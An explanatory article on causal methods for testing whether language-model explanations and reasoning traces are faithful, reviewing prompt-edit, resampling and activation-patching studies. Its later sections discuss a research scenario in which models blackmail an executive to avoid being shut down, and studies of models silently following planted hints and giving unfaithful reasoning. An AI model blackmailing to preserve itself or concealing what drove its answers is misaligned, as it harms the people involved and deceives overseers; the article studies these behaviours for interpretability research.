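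GPT-3.5 scores 0.72 on this question, even though it almost never mentions wealth, which has a large effect. The score is high because the concept it always mentions has the largest effect of the three. A user worried about bias would learn more from the individual rows than from the correlation.

Across 30 questions about social bias, the average scores were 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o. On 30 medical exam questions they were 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34, in the same order. The scores are too uncertain to rank the models with confidence. On social bias, for example, the 90 per cent interval runs from 0.42 to 1.00 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.24 to 0.86 for GPT-4o.

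One medical question described a 19-year-old who had collapsed at cheerleading practice and refused to eat. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's choice of treatment, at 0.32, but Claude's explanations never mentioned it. They almost always cited her vital signs and her refusal of further treatment, whose effects were 0.10 or less.

These results depend on the quality of GPT-4o's edits. Matton and colleagues found some errors in its output and note that the method can fail when concepts are correlated. Mayne and colleagues applied the same method to breast cancer records and got medically inconsistent records. After such an edit, the model's answer may change because of the inconsistency rather than the edited concept.

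*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a single run can't establish whether an explanation is faithful, because both the answer and the explanation can change on the next run. Sampling 50 times addresses this problem. The paper also reports that asking for an explanation can make a model's answers less accurate. Because the request is part of the prompt, an explanation obtained this way may not apply to the answer the model would have given without the request.

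### Explaining behaviour that nobody planted

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a program called CHIVE that looks for odd behaviour in ordinary use and tests possible causes. It starts with tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and samples 30 replies to each. An investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the replies and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs at least 30 per cent of the time. It also writes a yes-or-no question for detecting the behaviour in a single reply, and the question then stays fixed.

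The investigator next runs 5 to 15 experiments. In each, it edits the prompt, samples 30 new replies and has another model answer the fixed question for every reply. Finally, a judge scores how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation.

In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain an animation script that contained this function:

randomNum(max, min) = floor(random × max) + min,

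where "random" is a number from 0 up to but not including 1. The call randomNum(10, 2) therefore returns a whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 or made an equivalent mistake in 26 of 30 replies. When the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the mistake occurred in only 1 of 30.

Renaming one parameter at a time shows how the two names work together.

| First parameter | Second parameter | Replies with the mistake |
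|---|---|---|
| max | min | 87% |
| max | offset | about 7% |
| a | min | about 17% |
| a | b | about 3% |

This resembles the case in which ambulance advice required both symptoms. Renaming either parameter alone removes most of the error, so the separate reductions of 80 and 70 points add up to far more than the 83 points (25 of 30 replies) from renaming both. Calling the parameters "upper" and "lower" left the error rate at 57 per cent, which suggests that the error comes from what the names imply rather than the particular words.

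Other edits tested rival explanations. The mistake was about as common when the function appeared without the rest of the script, so the animation code was not responsible. Adding a comment that explained what each parameter did reduced the rate only to 73 per cent.

Karvonen and colleagues test predictors on claims about individual edits rather than treating the written explanations as ground truth, since many of those explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong. Each claim is that an edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They count a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and discard it if the change was in between.

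The gap between the thresholds reduces errors from sampling. If a behaviour occurs about half the time, the difference in its rate between two batches of 30 replies has a standard error of √(0.25/30 + 0.25/30), or about 13 percentage points. A measured change of 50 points is nearly four times that, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The false claims look plausible because they come from hypotheses the investigator thought worth testing. Karvonen and colleagues removed claims with vague mechanisms, edits that changed several things at once, or results that another agent could not reproduce. For Gemma, 1,294 of 4,433 claims remained after they also balanced the numbers of true and false claims. The main results therefore concern fairly common behaviours with identifiable causes, although the conclusions were similar with the discarded claims restored.

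### Whether activations help to predict an edit's effect

Karvonen and colleagues used these claims to test three tools that read activations, the numerical states inside a network. An activation oracle is a model that answers questions about activations. A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation in words. A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation down into a small number of labelled features. A predictor received the transcript and one claim, could call its tool up to five times, and gave the probability that the claim was true.

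The table gives each predictor's AUROC for the claims about Gemma. AUROC is the probability that a predictor ranks a random true claim above a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5.

| What the predictor could use | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Plus activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Plus natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
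| Plus sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two tools made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. Karvonen and colleagues found the same result when they allowed more tool calls and when they used claims about a different model, Qwen3-8B.

The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the part of the prompt under test and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. Among 479 true claims, the natural-language autoencoder's output stated the causal link for only three. In one case where the autoencoder misled the predictor, Gemma looked up a streamer called "xqc", whom the user had not mentioned, after copying the name from a default setting for an unrelated function. The autoencoder's descriptions referred to famous streamers, so the predictor concluded that changing the default would make no difference. Without the descriptions,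 the predictor had leaned towards the correct answer.

Karvonen and colleagues give several limits on this result:

- All three tools read activations. The causal links may be absent from activations, or present in a form that these tools don't reveal.
- The predictors could not change the prompt or the activations, because that would amount to running the experiment they were supposed to predict.
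- Nobody knows the best possible score, since some effects may be unpredictable without running the edit.
- The test covers only causes that an edit can isolate. Such tools matter most when no clean edit exists, for example when researchers want to know whether a model behaved well because it suspected a test but didn't say so.

The same kinds of tools have helped researchers find behaviours that other researchers deliberately trained into a model. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that those behaviours are easier to detect because they appear in the activations as concepts absent from the prompt. In ordinary use, the cause is already in the prompt, and it is difficult to tell which of many details matters.

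### Training models to predict the effects of edits

CHIVE's experiments can also serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues showed models their own transcripts and trained them to answer yes or no to claims about prompt edits. They used about 37,000 examples for Qwen3-8B and 40,000 for the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, which also acted as its own investigator.

Both models improved considerably on behaviours they had not seen in training, including those from a separate set of simulated conversations designed to provoke misconduct. The models' AUROC came within 0.03 of the score Opus 4.8 achieved by reading the same transcripts.

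The training also carried over to planted hints, which it had not targeted. In one test, users gave their own opinion on a moral dispute before asking for the model's, and the model was then asked whether removing the user's opinion would change its answer. Before training, Qwen3-8B always said yes. After training, it said yes in 82 per cent of the cases where removing the opinion did change the answer and 9 per cent of those where it didn't. The larger model always said no before training, and afterwards it still said yes in only 11 per cent of the cases where removing the opinion changed the answer.

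Training the models to write full explanations worked less well. These explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because their confident, specific claims about edits were often wrong.

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) train the reasoning a model writes before its answer. They add a hint to a question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is X". A second model reads the reasoning and predicts what the first would have answered without the hint. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning to acknowledge the hint's influence, and training favours the new version over the old.

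Before training, the second model detected 12 per cent of the answers that a hint had changed on a set of logic questions. After training, it detected 87 per cent, with a false alarm rate below 3 per cent. The trained model may still follow the hints. In one example, it wrote that it would have condemned a woman for eating her husband's doughnut, but would adjust its answer to match the user's opinion.

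Hase and Potts also tried more general questions, which another model wrote by making edits such as changing "most" to "least". They report improvements of 35 points with hints but only 2 with the general questions. Karvonen and colleagues cite this gap as evidence that results with planted hints may overstate how well a method works in general.

The two figures use different measures, however. Hase and Potts report accuracy for the general questions. For hints, they report the geometric mean of two rates: the share of influenced answers that the second model detects and the share of uninfluenced answers that it correctly identifies as uninfluenced. Suppose a hint changes 20 answers in 100, and the second model goes from detecting 4 of them to detecting 16, with no false alarms in either case. Its accuracy rises by 12 points, from 84 to 96 per cent, but the geometric mean rises by 45 points,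 from √0.2 to √0.8.

Part of the gap may therefore come from the choice of measure. Other results still suggest that the general questions are harder. On two of the four main datasets, the improvement came from the model's answers becoming easier to predict rather than from better reasoning text. A fifth dataset showed no improvement. Training on hints also failed to carry over to the general questions, and vice versa.

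### What a correct prediction shows about causes

Running a model on an edited prompt is an intervention, so a change in the output distribution is an effect of the edit. But someone can predict that change from correlations alone, just as people can use a barometer to predict a storm without knowing about air pressure.

Suppose a model decides loan applications on income alone but explains its refusals by saying the applicant is unemployed. In real records, people without jobs usually have low incomes. If income and employment change together in 90 per cent of the test cases, a reader who believes the explanation will be right 90 per cent of the time. Changing employment alone would show the explanation is wrong.

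Mayne and colleagues use real records that differ in one or two features, so their test may give credit to explanations of this kind. They chose real records because edits to a single feature can miss interactions and can produce cases that would never occur. But edits that separate rival explanations are more informative for finding the cause than edits that are merely typical.

An example from CHIVE shows why the choice of edit matters. Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb* every time, and its reasoning described the show as a big hit. The show was also first on the list. When the investigator moved it to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 replies. A reader who believed the model's explanation could have predicted its choice correctly for many edits that left the show at the top.

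Mayne and colleagues tested whether a model's own explanations contain anything that other models' explanations lack, by replacing them with explanations from other models that had given the same answer. In all five families, the substitutes provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit, even though the models that wrote them had no access to the first model's computation. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9 per cent with the models' own explanations and 31.7 per cent with substitutes.

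The remaining advantage, between 1.7 and 4.3 points, was consistent across the families. Mayne and colleagues take it as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of their own decisions. But a model's weights affect both its explanations and its answers to other questions, so when we compare several models, differences in their weights can act as a common cause. A model that relies heavily on cholesterol may mention it more often than other models, without examining how it reached this answer.

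Karvonen and colleagues found no advantage for a model predicting its own behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B and a Llama model of the same size on data about Qwen, and the two predicted the effects of edits on Qwen about equally well. The same was true when both were trained on data about Llama. Earlier studies had conflicting results, and an advantage might still appear with more training data.

If a model correctly predicts that renaming two parameters will remove an error, the claim is true however the model arrived at it. How it arrived at the prediction matters more when nobody can run the edit, because then we have to rely on the model's record in other cases, which may not carry over. When Hase and Potts trained a model to acknowledge hints in favour of an answer, their score rose from 34 to 72 per cent for such hints, but only from 53 to 57 per cent for hints against an answer.

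## Reasoning text the model wrote itself

People often read a model's chain of thought to find out why it answered as it did. The reasoning is an effect of the prompt and, once written, can be a cause of the answer:

prompt → reasoning → answer

The prompt also affects the answer directly. To learn how one step of reasoning affected the answer, we can stop the model partway, change what it has written and let it continue.

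### Inserting a sentence and sampling it

Let h be everything the model has read and written so far, and let s be the next sentence. We can type s after h ourselves, or let the model continue from h many times and keep the runs in which it happened to write s. Either way, the text is now h followed by s. The same tokens produce the same activations, and these determine the probabilities of whatever comes next. With y for the final answer,

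P(y | h, do(s)) = P(y | h, s).

The equality for whole prompts also applies to a longer prefix made up of the prompt and the reasoning text the model wrote. The tokens must match, not just the characters, because software may split typed text into different tokens from the ones the model produced.

The network keeps no separate record of which words it sampled. It may be able to compute from h that s was unlikely, and then write text that questions it, but it would do so with the same probability if it had sampled s itself. The oddness of a sentence can therefore affect what the model writes next, but the effect is the same whether somebody inserted the sentence or the model sampled it.

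### Counting traces

The equality between intervening and conditioning applies to continuations of the same earlier text. Comparing whole traces (complete samples of reasoning) mixes many different earlier texts, which can confound the comparison.

Suppose that halfway through a maths problem, half of a model's traces are orderly and half are muddled. The model next writes "Let me check that again" in 10 per cent of the orderly traces and 60 per cent of the muddled ones. It reaches the right answer in 90 per cent of the orderly traces and 40 per cent of the muddled ones, whether or not it writes the sentence.

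Traces with the sentence then succeed 47 per cent of the time (0.33/0.70), and traces without it 75 per cent of the time (0.97/1.30). Checking seems harmful, although it has no effect. If we sample many continuations from the same point in one trace, with and without the sentence, the difference disappears.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview job applicants, and sampled new continuations from each sentence of its reasoning. Traces that contained "Therefore, the answer is no" ended in "no" 99 per cent of the time, but the sentence itself had a minuscule effect because the earlier reasoning had already settled the answer. A less conspicuous remark, that the question was only whether to *interview* the candidate, had more influence. It raised the probability of a "yes" for all eight résumés, by 1 to 8 percentage points.

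In the same study, some versions of each résumé had a name typical of a Black woman and others a name typical of a White man. A regression on which kinds of sentence appeared in each trace attributed 77.5 per cent of the difference in decisions to those sentences. Macar and colleagues point out that this regression doesn't use resampling. A sentence that merely announces the decision could therefore seem to account for much of the bias.

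### Early experiments that edited the reasoning

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, were among the first to test the arrow from reasoning to answer. They sampled 100 chains of thought for each question in eight multiple-choice test sets, mostly from a model with 175 billion parameters, and altered them in four ways:

- They cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for the answer at once.
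- They put a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there.
- They reworded the beginning and let the model continue.
- They replaced all the reasoning with dots.

The reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60 per cent of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10 per cent on three sets of science questions. Dots in place of the reasoning didn't improve accuracy, so the extra computation alone does not explain why reasoning helps. Rewording the reasoning made little difference, which is evidence against the idea that the choice of words carries hidden useful information. On seven of the eight test sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than the largest model did. Lanham and colleagues suggest this is because larger models can more often predict the answer without reasoning.

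The test with mistakes is the hardest to interpret. If the answer stays the same, the model may have ignored its reasoning, in which case the reasoning had no influence, or it may have used the reasoning closely enough to correct the mistake in the sentences that followed. If the answer changes, the mistake may not be the cause, since a fresh continuation sometimes leads to a different answer even without a mistake.

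Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, also tested the direct arrow. They kept the instruction fixed and replaced the reasoning with a correct or a corrupted version. Then they kept the reasoning fixed and either reworded the instruction or added a hint at a wrong answer. They assigned each of 24 combinations of model and task to one of four causal structures, based on which changes had a statistically significant effect on accuracy.

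| Structure | What affects the answer | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Causal chain | The reasoning only | 4 |
| Common cause | The instruction only | 5 |
| Full connection | Both | 10 |
| Isolation | Neither | 5 |

How much GPT-3.5's answer depends on its written reasoning can vary greatly with the task. On school maths problems, corrupting the numbers in its reasoning cut accuracy from 74 to 2 per cent, while supplying correct reasoning raised it to 100 per cent. When the task was to add two long numbers, the model wrote out the addition column by column, but neither change to this reasoning had a significant effect. A misleading hint in the instruction, however, cut accuracy from 78 to 23 per cent.

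A missing arrow in this classification means only that a test found no significant effect. Misleading hints lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy by 2.5 points on FOLIO, a set of 204 logic problems, and by 1.7 points on 600 problems from ProofWriter, but only the ProofWriter drop was significant. Bao and colleagues therefore classed FOLIO as a causal chain, though a larger sample might have revealed a direct effect there too. In cases classed as "isolation", the model may still have answered straight from the question, which stayed the same in every test.

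Full connection was the most common structure, and it violates the front-door method's assumption that the prompt affects the answer only through the reasoning.

### Resampling from inside the reasoning

Macar and colleagues argue that researchers should use alternatives generated by the model instead of writing edits themselves. Their main case is a fictional scenario in which a model plays Alex, an AI assistant with access to a company's email. The emails show that Kyle, the head of technology, will wipe Alex at 5 p.m. and is having an affair.

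They collected 20 traces that ended in blackmail from each of four reasoning models. For each sentence in a trace, they had the model continue 100 times from the point just before it. Another model sorted the outcomes into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail. The importance of a sentence is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ Q(k) ln [Q(k)/P(k)], which Matton and colleagues also used for edited questions.

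Here P is the distribution of outcomes when the trace keeps s, and Q is the distribution of outcomes when the model wrote something different in its place. A program turns each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and counts a replacement as different if its similarity to s is below the median. The runs for both distributions start from the same earlier text, so that text can't confound the comparison.

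Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) object to this measure in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* for several reasons. It doesn't show whether an outcome became more or less likely, and it grows when probability moves between outcomes that nobody asked about. In the blackmail study, a shift from whistleblowing to deception would increase it even if the rate of blackmail stayed the same. It is also unreliable when the model nearly always writes s at that point. If 97 of 100 runs repeat the sentence, Q is estimated from the other three, and if all 100 do, Q is undefined because positivity fails.

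They prefer to measure a step's *advantage*, a term from reinforcement learning:

A = P(y | h, s) − P(y | h).

The second term uses every continuation from h, including those in which the model writes s again, so it needs no judgement about which sentences are different. The price is that the advantage depends on how predictable the step was. If the model writes s, or something equivalent, with probability p, then

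A = (1 − p) × [P(y | h, s) − P(y | h, something else)].

Suppose that writing something other than s would lower the probability of the right answer by 0.8. The advantage of s is then 0.4 if the model writes s half the time, but only 0.008 if it writes s 99 per cent of the time. Du and colleagues accept this consequence, noting that when a model reliably solves a logic problem, a step can be logically necessary and still have zero advantage. Advantage therefore identifies the steps that changed the model's chance of answering correctly, which may not be the steps the answer depended on.

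In one of their examples, a model solving a geometry problem wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and the probability of its eventual answer did not change. When it later wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, the probability rose from about 52 to 94 per cent. Only about 2 per cent of steps in a small Qwen model's maths solutions clearly shifted the probability by more than 10 points.

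Readers can't easily pick these steps out. Du and colleagues asked other language models to find them from the text alone, and the best untrained judge reached only a ninth of the highest score possible given the noise in the measurements. After training, judges reached about half of that maximum on solutions that ended in a wrong answer, but 10 to 20 per cent on correct solutions.

Resampling also takes a lot of compute, since a trace of 200 sentences with 100 continuations each requires 20,000 runs. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) makes this objection and adds that resampling is less "local" than its own method. Resampling measures a sentence's effect on the outcome through everything that follows it, while the paper's method fits a causal model of how each part of a single given trace depends on the parts before it.

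### When a deleted thought comes back

When a sentence s is removed from its reasoning, a model may write much the same thing a few sentences later. Macar and colleagues measure this tendency as *resilience*. After resampling from s, a program searches the new text for the sentence closest to s in meaning. If the match is close enough, the program resamples from that sentence and repeats the search. The resilience of s is the number of rounds its content survives.

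They then define a stricter measure, importance++, which uses the same formula but restricts Q to traces in which neither the replacement nor any later sentence resembles s.

In the blackmail traces, plain importance was about the same for every kind of sentence, but importance++ was higher for sentences that formed a plan, such as a proposal to email Kyle and threaten to expose him. For statements of self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", importance++ was about 0.001 to 0.003. If a model blackmails Kyle half the time, a divergence of 0.002 corresponds to a change of about 3 percentage points. The self-preservation statements were also the least resilient in all four models. Macar and colleagues conclude that these statements probably work more as rationalisations than as causes of the blackmail.

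It is less clear whether importance++ measures the effect of an intervention. Whether a thought returns is an effect of what the model wrote after the deletion and may be closely tied to the outcome, so selecting traces in which the thought never returns can also select for the outcome.

Suppose a model blackmails Kyle in 58 per cent of runs, and replacing one planning sentence does not change that rate. After the replacement, the model comes back to the plan in 60 per cent of runs, and 90 per cent of these end in blackmail. In the other 40 per cent it never comes back to the plan, and 10 per cent of these end in blackmail. Suppose also that whenever the model comes back to the plan, we can return to that point and resample the sentence until the plan no longer comes back, and that half of the runs treated this way end in blackmail.

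| What we do after replacing the sentence | Rate of blackmail |
|---|---|
| Keep every run | 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.58 |
| Keep only runs in which the plan never returns | 0.10 |
| Redraw the sentence whenever the plan returns | 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.34 |

The 0.34 is an intervention effect because it shows what would happen under a rule we could impose on the model. The 0.10 is not an intervention effect, since it mostly reflects the selection of runs in which the model was going to leave Kyle alone anyway. Constrained decoding differs in the same way from generating freely and discarding outputs that break the format.

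The formula for importance++, as written, corresponds to the 0.10. But the traces come from the resilience procedure, which redraws sentences when their content returns, so the published values may be closer to the effect of the rule. Some selection remains, because the procedure stops after a maximum number of rounds and the measure leaves out any trace in which the thought has survived.

This selection matters most for the planning sentences. A model seldom blackmails without first planning to, so traces with no such plan will contain little blackmail regardless of any one sentence's effect. The low score for self-preservation is easier to believe because models stopped producing those statements within a few rounds, which leaves few persistent cases to exclude.

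Even so, a weak effect of the sentences doesn't show that the threat of being wiped had no effect. The emails announcing the wipe stay in the prompt when "My primary goal is survival" is deleted from the reasoning, and we learn little from deleting one cue while another remains. Macar and colleagues say that the finding isn't definitive. A more direct test of the motive would be to remove the planned shutdown from the emails and count how often the model still blackmails Kyle.

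### Sentences the model would not have written

Text is on-policy if the model could plausibly have produced it where it appears, and off-policy otherwise. Macar and colleagues compared the two by inserting sentences that might discourage blackmail or whistleblowing, for example by expressing doubt or raising an ethical concern. The off-policy sentences were handwritten or came from traces by another model or by the same model in other contexts. To get on-policy sentences, they sampled candidates from the model at the insertion point and kept those with the intended meaning.

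Most off-policy sentences had almost no effect on the final outcome. On-policy sentences had larger effects, and some eliminated the blackmail. Macar and colleagues also examined the text immediately after each insertion and repeated the comparison on maths problems. The table shows how often the model ignored the inserted sentence and how often it changed its plan. In the remaining cases, it acknowledged the sentence but kept its plan.

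| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: ignored / changed plan | Whistleblowing: ignored / changed plan | Maths: ignored / changed plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another model | 26% / 64% | 26% / 71% | 24% / 50% |
| Handwritten | 25% / 65% | 14% / 79% | 9% / 65% |
| Same model, other context | 28% / 62% | 18% / 78% | 23% / 49% |
| Resampled on the spot | 11% / 67% | 7% / 87% | 32% / 55% |

The same sentence after the same text has the same effect on a model, whoever wrote it. If the on-policy method and a human author both produced "But I'm not sure" at the same point in the same trace, the two continuations would have identical distributions. The gap must therefore come from which sentences each method selects or where it places them, not from who wrote them.

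The study's examples suggest that the choice of sentence matters. One handwritten insertion, "Actually, I'm not sure about this", would fit almost anywhere. A resampled sentence, "However, that's speculative", questioned the specific idea the model had just raised, that Kyle's lover might have his passcode, and the model dropped it.

Where the doubts appear could also contribute, because resampling produces a doubt only where the model might have expressed one. Suppose a sentence of doubt lowers the probability of blackmail by 40 points when the model's choice is still open and has no effect when the choice is settled. Handwritten doubts split equally between the two situations would lower the probability by 20 points on average, while resampled doubts would lower it by 40 if they appeared only when the choice was open.

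Improbable sentences don't always have weak effects. Highly probable sentences are the more constrained ones, because the probability-weighted average outcome over all the sentences the model might write next must equal P(y | h). Suppose the model blackmails Kyle in 80 per cent of continuations from h and writes s in 90 per cent of them. Even if every continuation without s ended in blackmail, the rate after s could not be below (0.8 − 0.1)/0.9, or about 78 per cent. The average puts no such limit on an improbable sentence. A handwritten "I have decided to accept the shutdown" might have a larger effect than any of the mild doubts in the experiment.

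The maths results also count against a general rule, because on maths problems the models ignored resampled sentences more often than handwritten ones. Macar and colleagues suggest that a correction in mathematics depends less on its context. In a further test on blackmail, they gave an AI agent access to token probabilities to help it compose insertions. Its insertions still worked less well than resampled sentences, so a high probability is evidently not enough to make an insertion as effective.

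Planted text can also have strong effects. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports that hints inserted into the reasoning of three models influenced their replies, based on 100 replies sampled per question in each condition.

An off-policy insertion therefore correctly measures only the effect of the inserted sentence at that point in the reasoning. It is a mistake to treat the result as an estimate of what the model's own doubts do when they arise.

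### Reasoning written under a hint

When a hint changes a model's answer but the reasoning never mentions the hint, the hint may have affected the answer directly, or it may have changed the reasoning, which then changed the answer. Mediation analysis separates these routes by pairing a hinted prompt with reasoning written without the hint, and an unhinted prompt with reasoning written with it.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, write x for a question, x_h for the same question with a hint, and c and c_h for the reasoning that the model produces for each. With p for the probability of the hinted answer, the average effects are

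direct effect = E[p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)]

indirect effect = E[p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)].

Suppose p is 0.1 with neither the hint nor the hinted reasoning, 0.3 with the hint alone, 0.6 with the hinted reasoning alone and 0.9 with both. The direct effect is 0.2 and the indirect effect is 0.5. The total effect is 0.8, so the remaining 0.1 arises only when the two occur together.

They applied this to reasoning that, according to another model, did not mention the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the indirect effect was above zero for all three of the smaller models and all three sets of questions. The direct effect was generally larger for hints hidden in the prompt's metadata, while the indirect effect was generally larger for a pattern of black squares that marked the supposed answer. In the larger Qwen-3-32B, however, reasoning under a metadata hint made the hinted answer *less* likely.

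Two things make these results less conclusive. The model that checked for mentions of the hint found only 31 per cent of them, so some of the reasoning classed as not mentioning the hint probably did. The model may also state its conclusion in the chain of thought before giving its official answer. If the hinted reasoning ends with "so it must be B", a model that reads it will tend to answer B, even if all the preceding reasoning was a rationalisation.

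An experiment by Macar and colleagues helps with the problem of the stated conclusion because it adds the transplanted reasoning one sentence at a time. They gave a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model exam questions with and without a professor's endorsement of a wrong answer, and found 40 questions on which this hint raised the probability of that answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each question, they picked a reasoning trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They copied the trace's first sentence into a prompt without the hint and had the model finish the response 100 times, then did the same with the first two sentences, and so on until they had included the whole trace.

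The share of runs that gave the hinted answer usually rose gradually rather than jumping at one decisive sentence. The model also wrote "Wait" 30 per cent less often when it had seen a hint. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning", a series of slightly biased choices about which facts to recall and when to reconsider.

However, part of the rise would occur without any bias, because every trace they chose had ended in the hinted answer. Similarly, if we toss a fair coin nine times and keep only the sequences with more heads than tails, the lead of heads will tend to grow during those sequences. A random sample of hinted traces, whatever their answers, would avoid this problem. When we transplant a model's *unhinted* reasoning into the same unhinted prompt, the probability of any given answer stays level on average from one sentence to the next, so an average rise in the random sample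 would be due to the hint.

Results from Du and colleagues seem to support the opposite conclusion. They asked a small Qwen model to make 100 moral judgements, with and without a hint. At least one reasoning step clearly changed the probability of the final answer in 58 per cent of traces without the hint, but in only 15 per cent with it. In the example they show, the hinted answer was almost certain before the reasoning began.

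The two studies used different models and tasks, and they also measured different effects. Du and colleagues left the hint in the prompt while they resampled, so the model could follow it whatever the reasoning contained. Macar and colleagues removed the hint, so it could affect the answer only through the reasoning. The same trace could therefore have almost no effect in the first test and a large one in the second.

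## Activations inside the network

A network processes a prompt in stages called layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Researchers can read and overwrite these activations, so they can also look for the causes of a reply inside the network. However, conditioning on a single activation usually gives a different result from intervening on it. The prompt causes all the activations, so one of them can predict the reply perfectly without affecting it.

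Suppose activations A and B both equal 1 when the prompt mentions a weapon and 0 otherwise, but later layers use only A:

B ← prompt → A → reply

The model refuses with probability 0.9 if A is 1 and 0.1 if A is 0, and half of all prompts mention a weapon.

| Activation | Refusal rate when we observe 1 or 0 | Refusal rate when we set it to 1 or 0 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.9 or 0.1 |
| B | 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.5 or 0.5 |

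B is like the barometer's needle. Setting B does not change A, so the refusal rate is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5 whichever value B is given. The two columns agree for A only because, in this example, the prompt affects the reply only through A.

Adjusting for the prompt can't separate A from B, because positivity fails. Given the prompt, an activation has only one value, so no log will contain a weapon prompt with B at 0. Written reasoning doesn't have this problem, since a model can sample different sentences after the same text. To give an activation another value, we have to overwrite it, which puts the network in a state it would not have reached from that prompt.

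Intervening on activations again equals conditioning if we overwrite enough of them. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that replacing a whole layer, at every token, with its values from another prompt of the same length gives exactly that prompt's output scores. The original prompt can affect the next token only through that layer, so replacing all of it removes the prompt's influence. The difficulty arises because researchers want to explain a reply by a small part of the network's state.

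### Probing and ablation

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from activations. To build one for sentiment, researchers run the model on texts labelled positive or negative, record the activations at one layer, train the classifier on those activations and test it on new texts. In the example above, a probe for refusal would work equally well on A and B.

A probe's high accuracy shows that the information is present, not that the model uses it, and some of the accuracy may come from the probe's own training. Joshi and colleagues cite experiments in which probes learned even randomly assigned labels. The same difference between having information and using it may help explain why tools that read activations did not improve predictions about prompt edits.

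Ablation removes an activation to test whether the model uses it. Researchers set the activation to zero, or to its average over many prompts, let the later layers recompute, and compare the output with the original. Setting B to zero changes nothing, while setting A to zero cuts refusals of weapon prompts from 90 to 10 per cent. But zero is not always neutral. If A were 0 for weapon prompts and 1 for the rest, setting it to zero would make the model treat every prompt as a weapon prompt.

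Amnesic probing combines the two methods by deleting whatever a linear classifier could use to predict a property. *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models* (Davies, Jiang and Zhai, 2023) reviews its results on BERT, an early language model that relied to varying degrees on properties such as parts of speech. When researchers deleted a property from early layers, later layers could often recover it, probably because BERT also encoded it in a nonlinear form. An ablation with no effect may therefore have failed to remove the information. Davies and colleagues set the property instead of deleting it, by altering the activations until a probe predicts a different value.

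### Later layers that compensate

An ablation can also remove a component completely and still have little effect, because other components make up for it. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that ablating one attention layer (a layer that moves information between tokens) caused another to compensate.

Suppose an attention head, one of the parallel units in an attention layer, adds 2 points to the score of the right answer. If we remove it and let the rest of the network respond, a later head adds 1.5 points more than usual, so the score falls by only 0.5. If we also hold the later head at its original output, the score falls by 2, which is the first head's normal contribution. Both figures are correct, but they measure the effects of different interventions.

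In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found that when one component's contribution is removed, the rest of the network often compensates. They saw this in models of several families and sizes. The compensation was usually incomplete and varied greatly between prompts, sometimes exceeding what was lost. Part of it comes from a step near the end of the network that rescales the final state. If removing one contribution makes that state smaller, the rescaling enlarges the others.

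### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces an activation with its value from another prompt. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate it with a model that knows where landmarks are:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store the activation of one component.
2. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in", but replace that component's activation with the stored one.
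3. See whether the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome".

Let a be the Eiffel Tower prompt, b the Colosseum prompt and M(x) the component's activation on prompt x. Let Y(x, m) be the probability of "Paris" when the prompt is x and the component has the value m. We can patch in either direction:

effect of putting the Eiffel Tower value in = Y(b, M(a)) − Y(b, M(b))

effect of taking it out = Y(a, M(a)) − Y(a, M(b)).

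The prompt, the weights and every activation that doesn't depend on the component are the same on both sides of each difference. The network recomputes the activations that do depend on it. This is the mediation analysis that researchers applied to hints and written reasoning, with an activation in place of the reasoning.

The two effects can be very different. In the table below, "the rest" means every route from the prompt that bypasses the component, and the first four figures are probabilities of "Paris".

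| How the routes combine | Neither has its Eiffel Tower value | Component only | The rest only | Both | Effect of putting it in | Effect of taking it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 |
| The answer requires both | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.8 |

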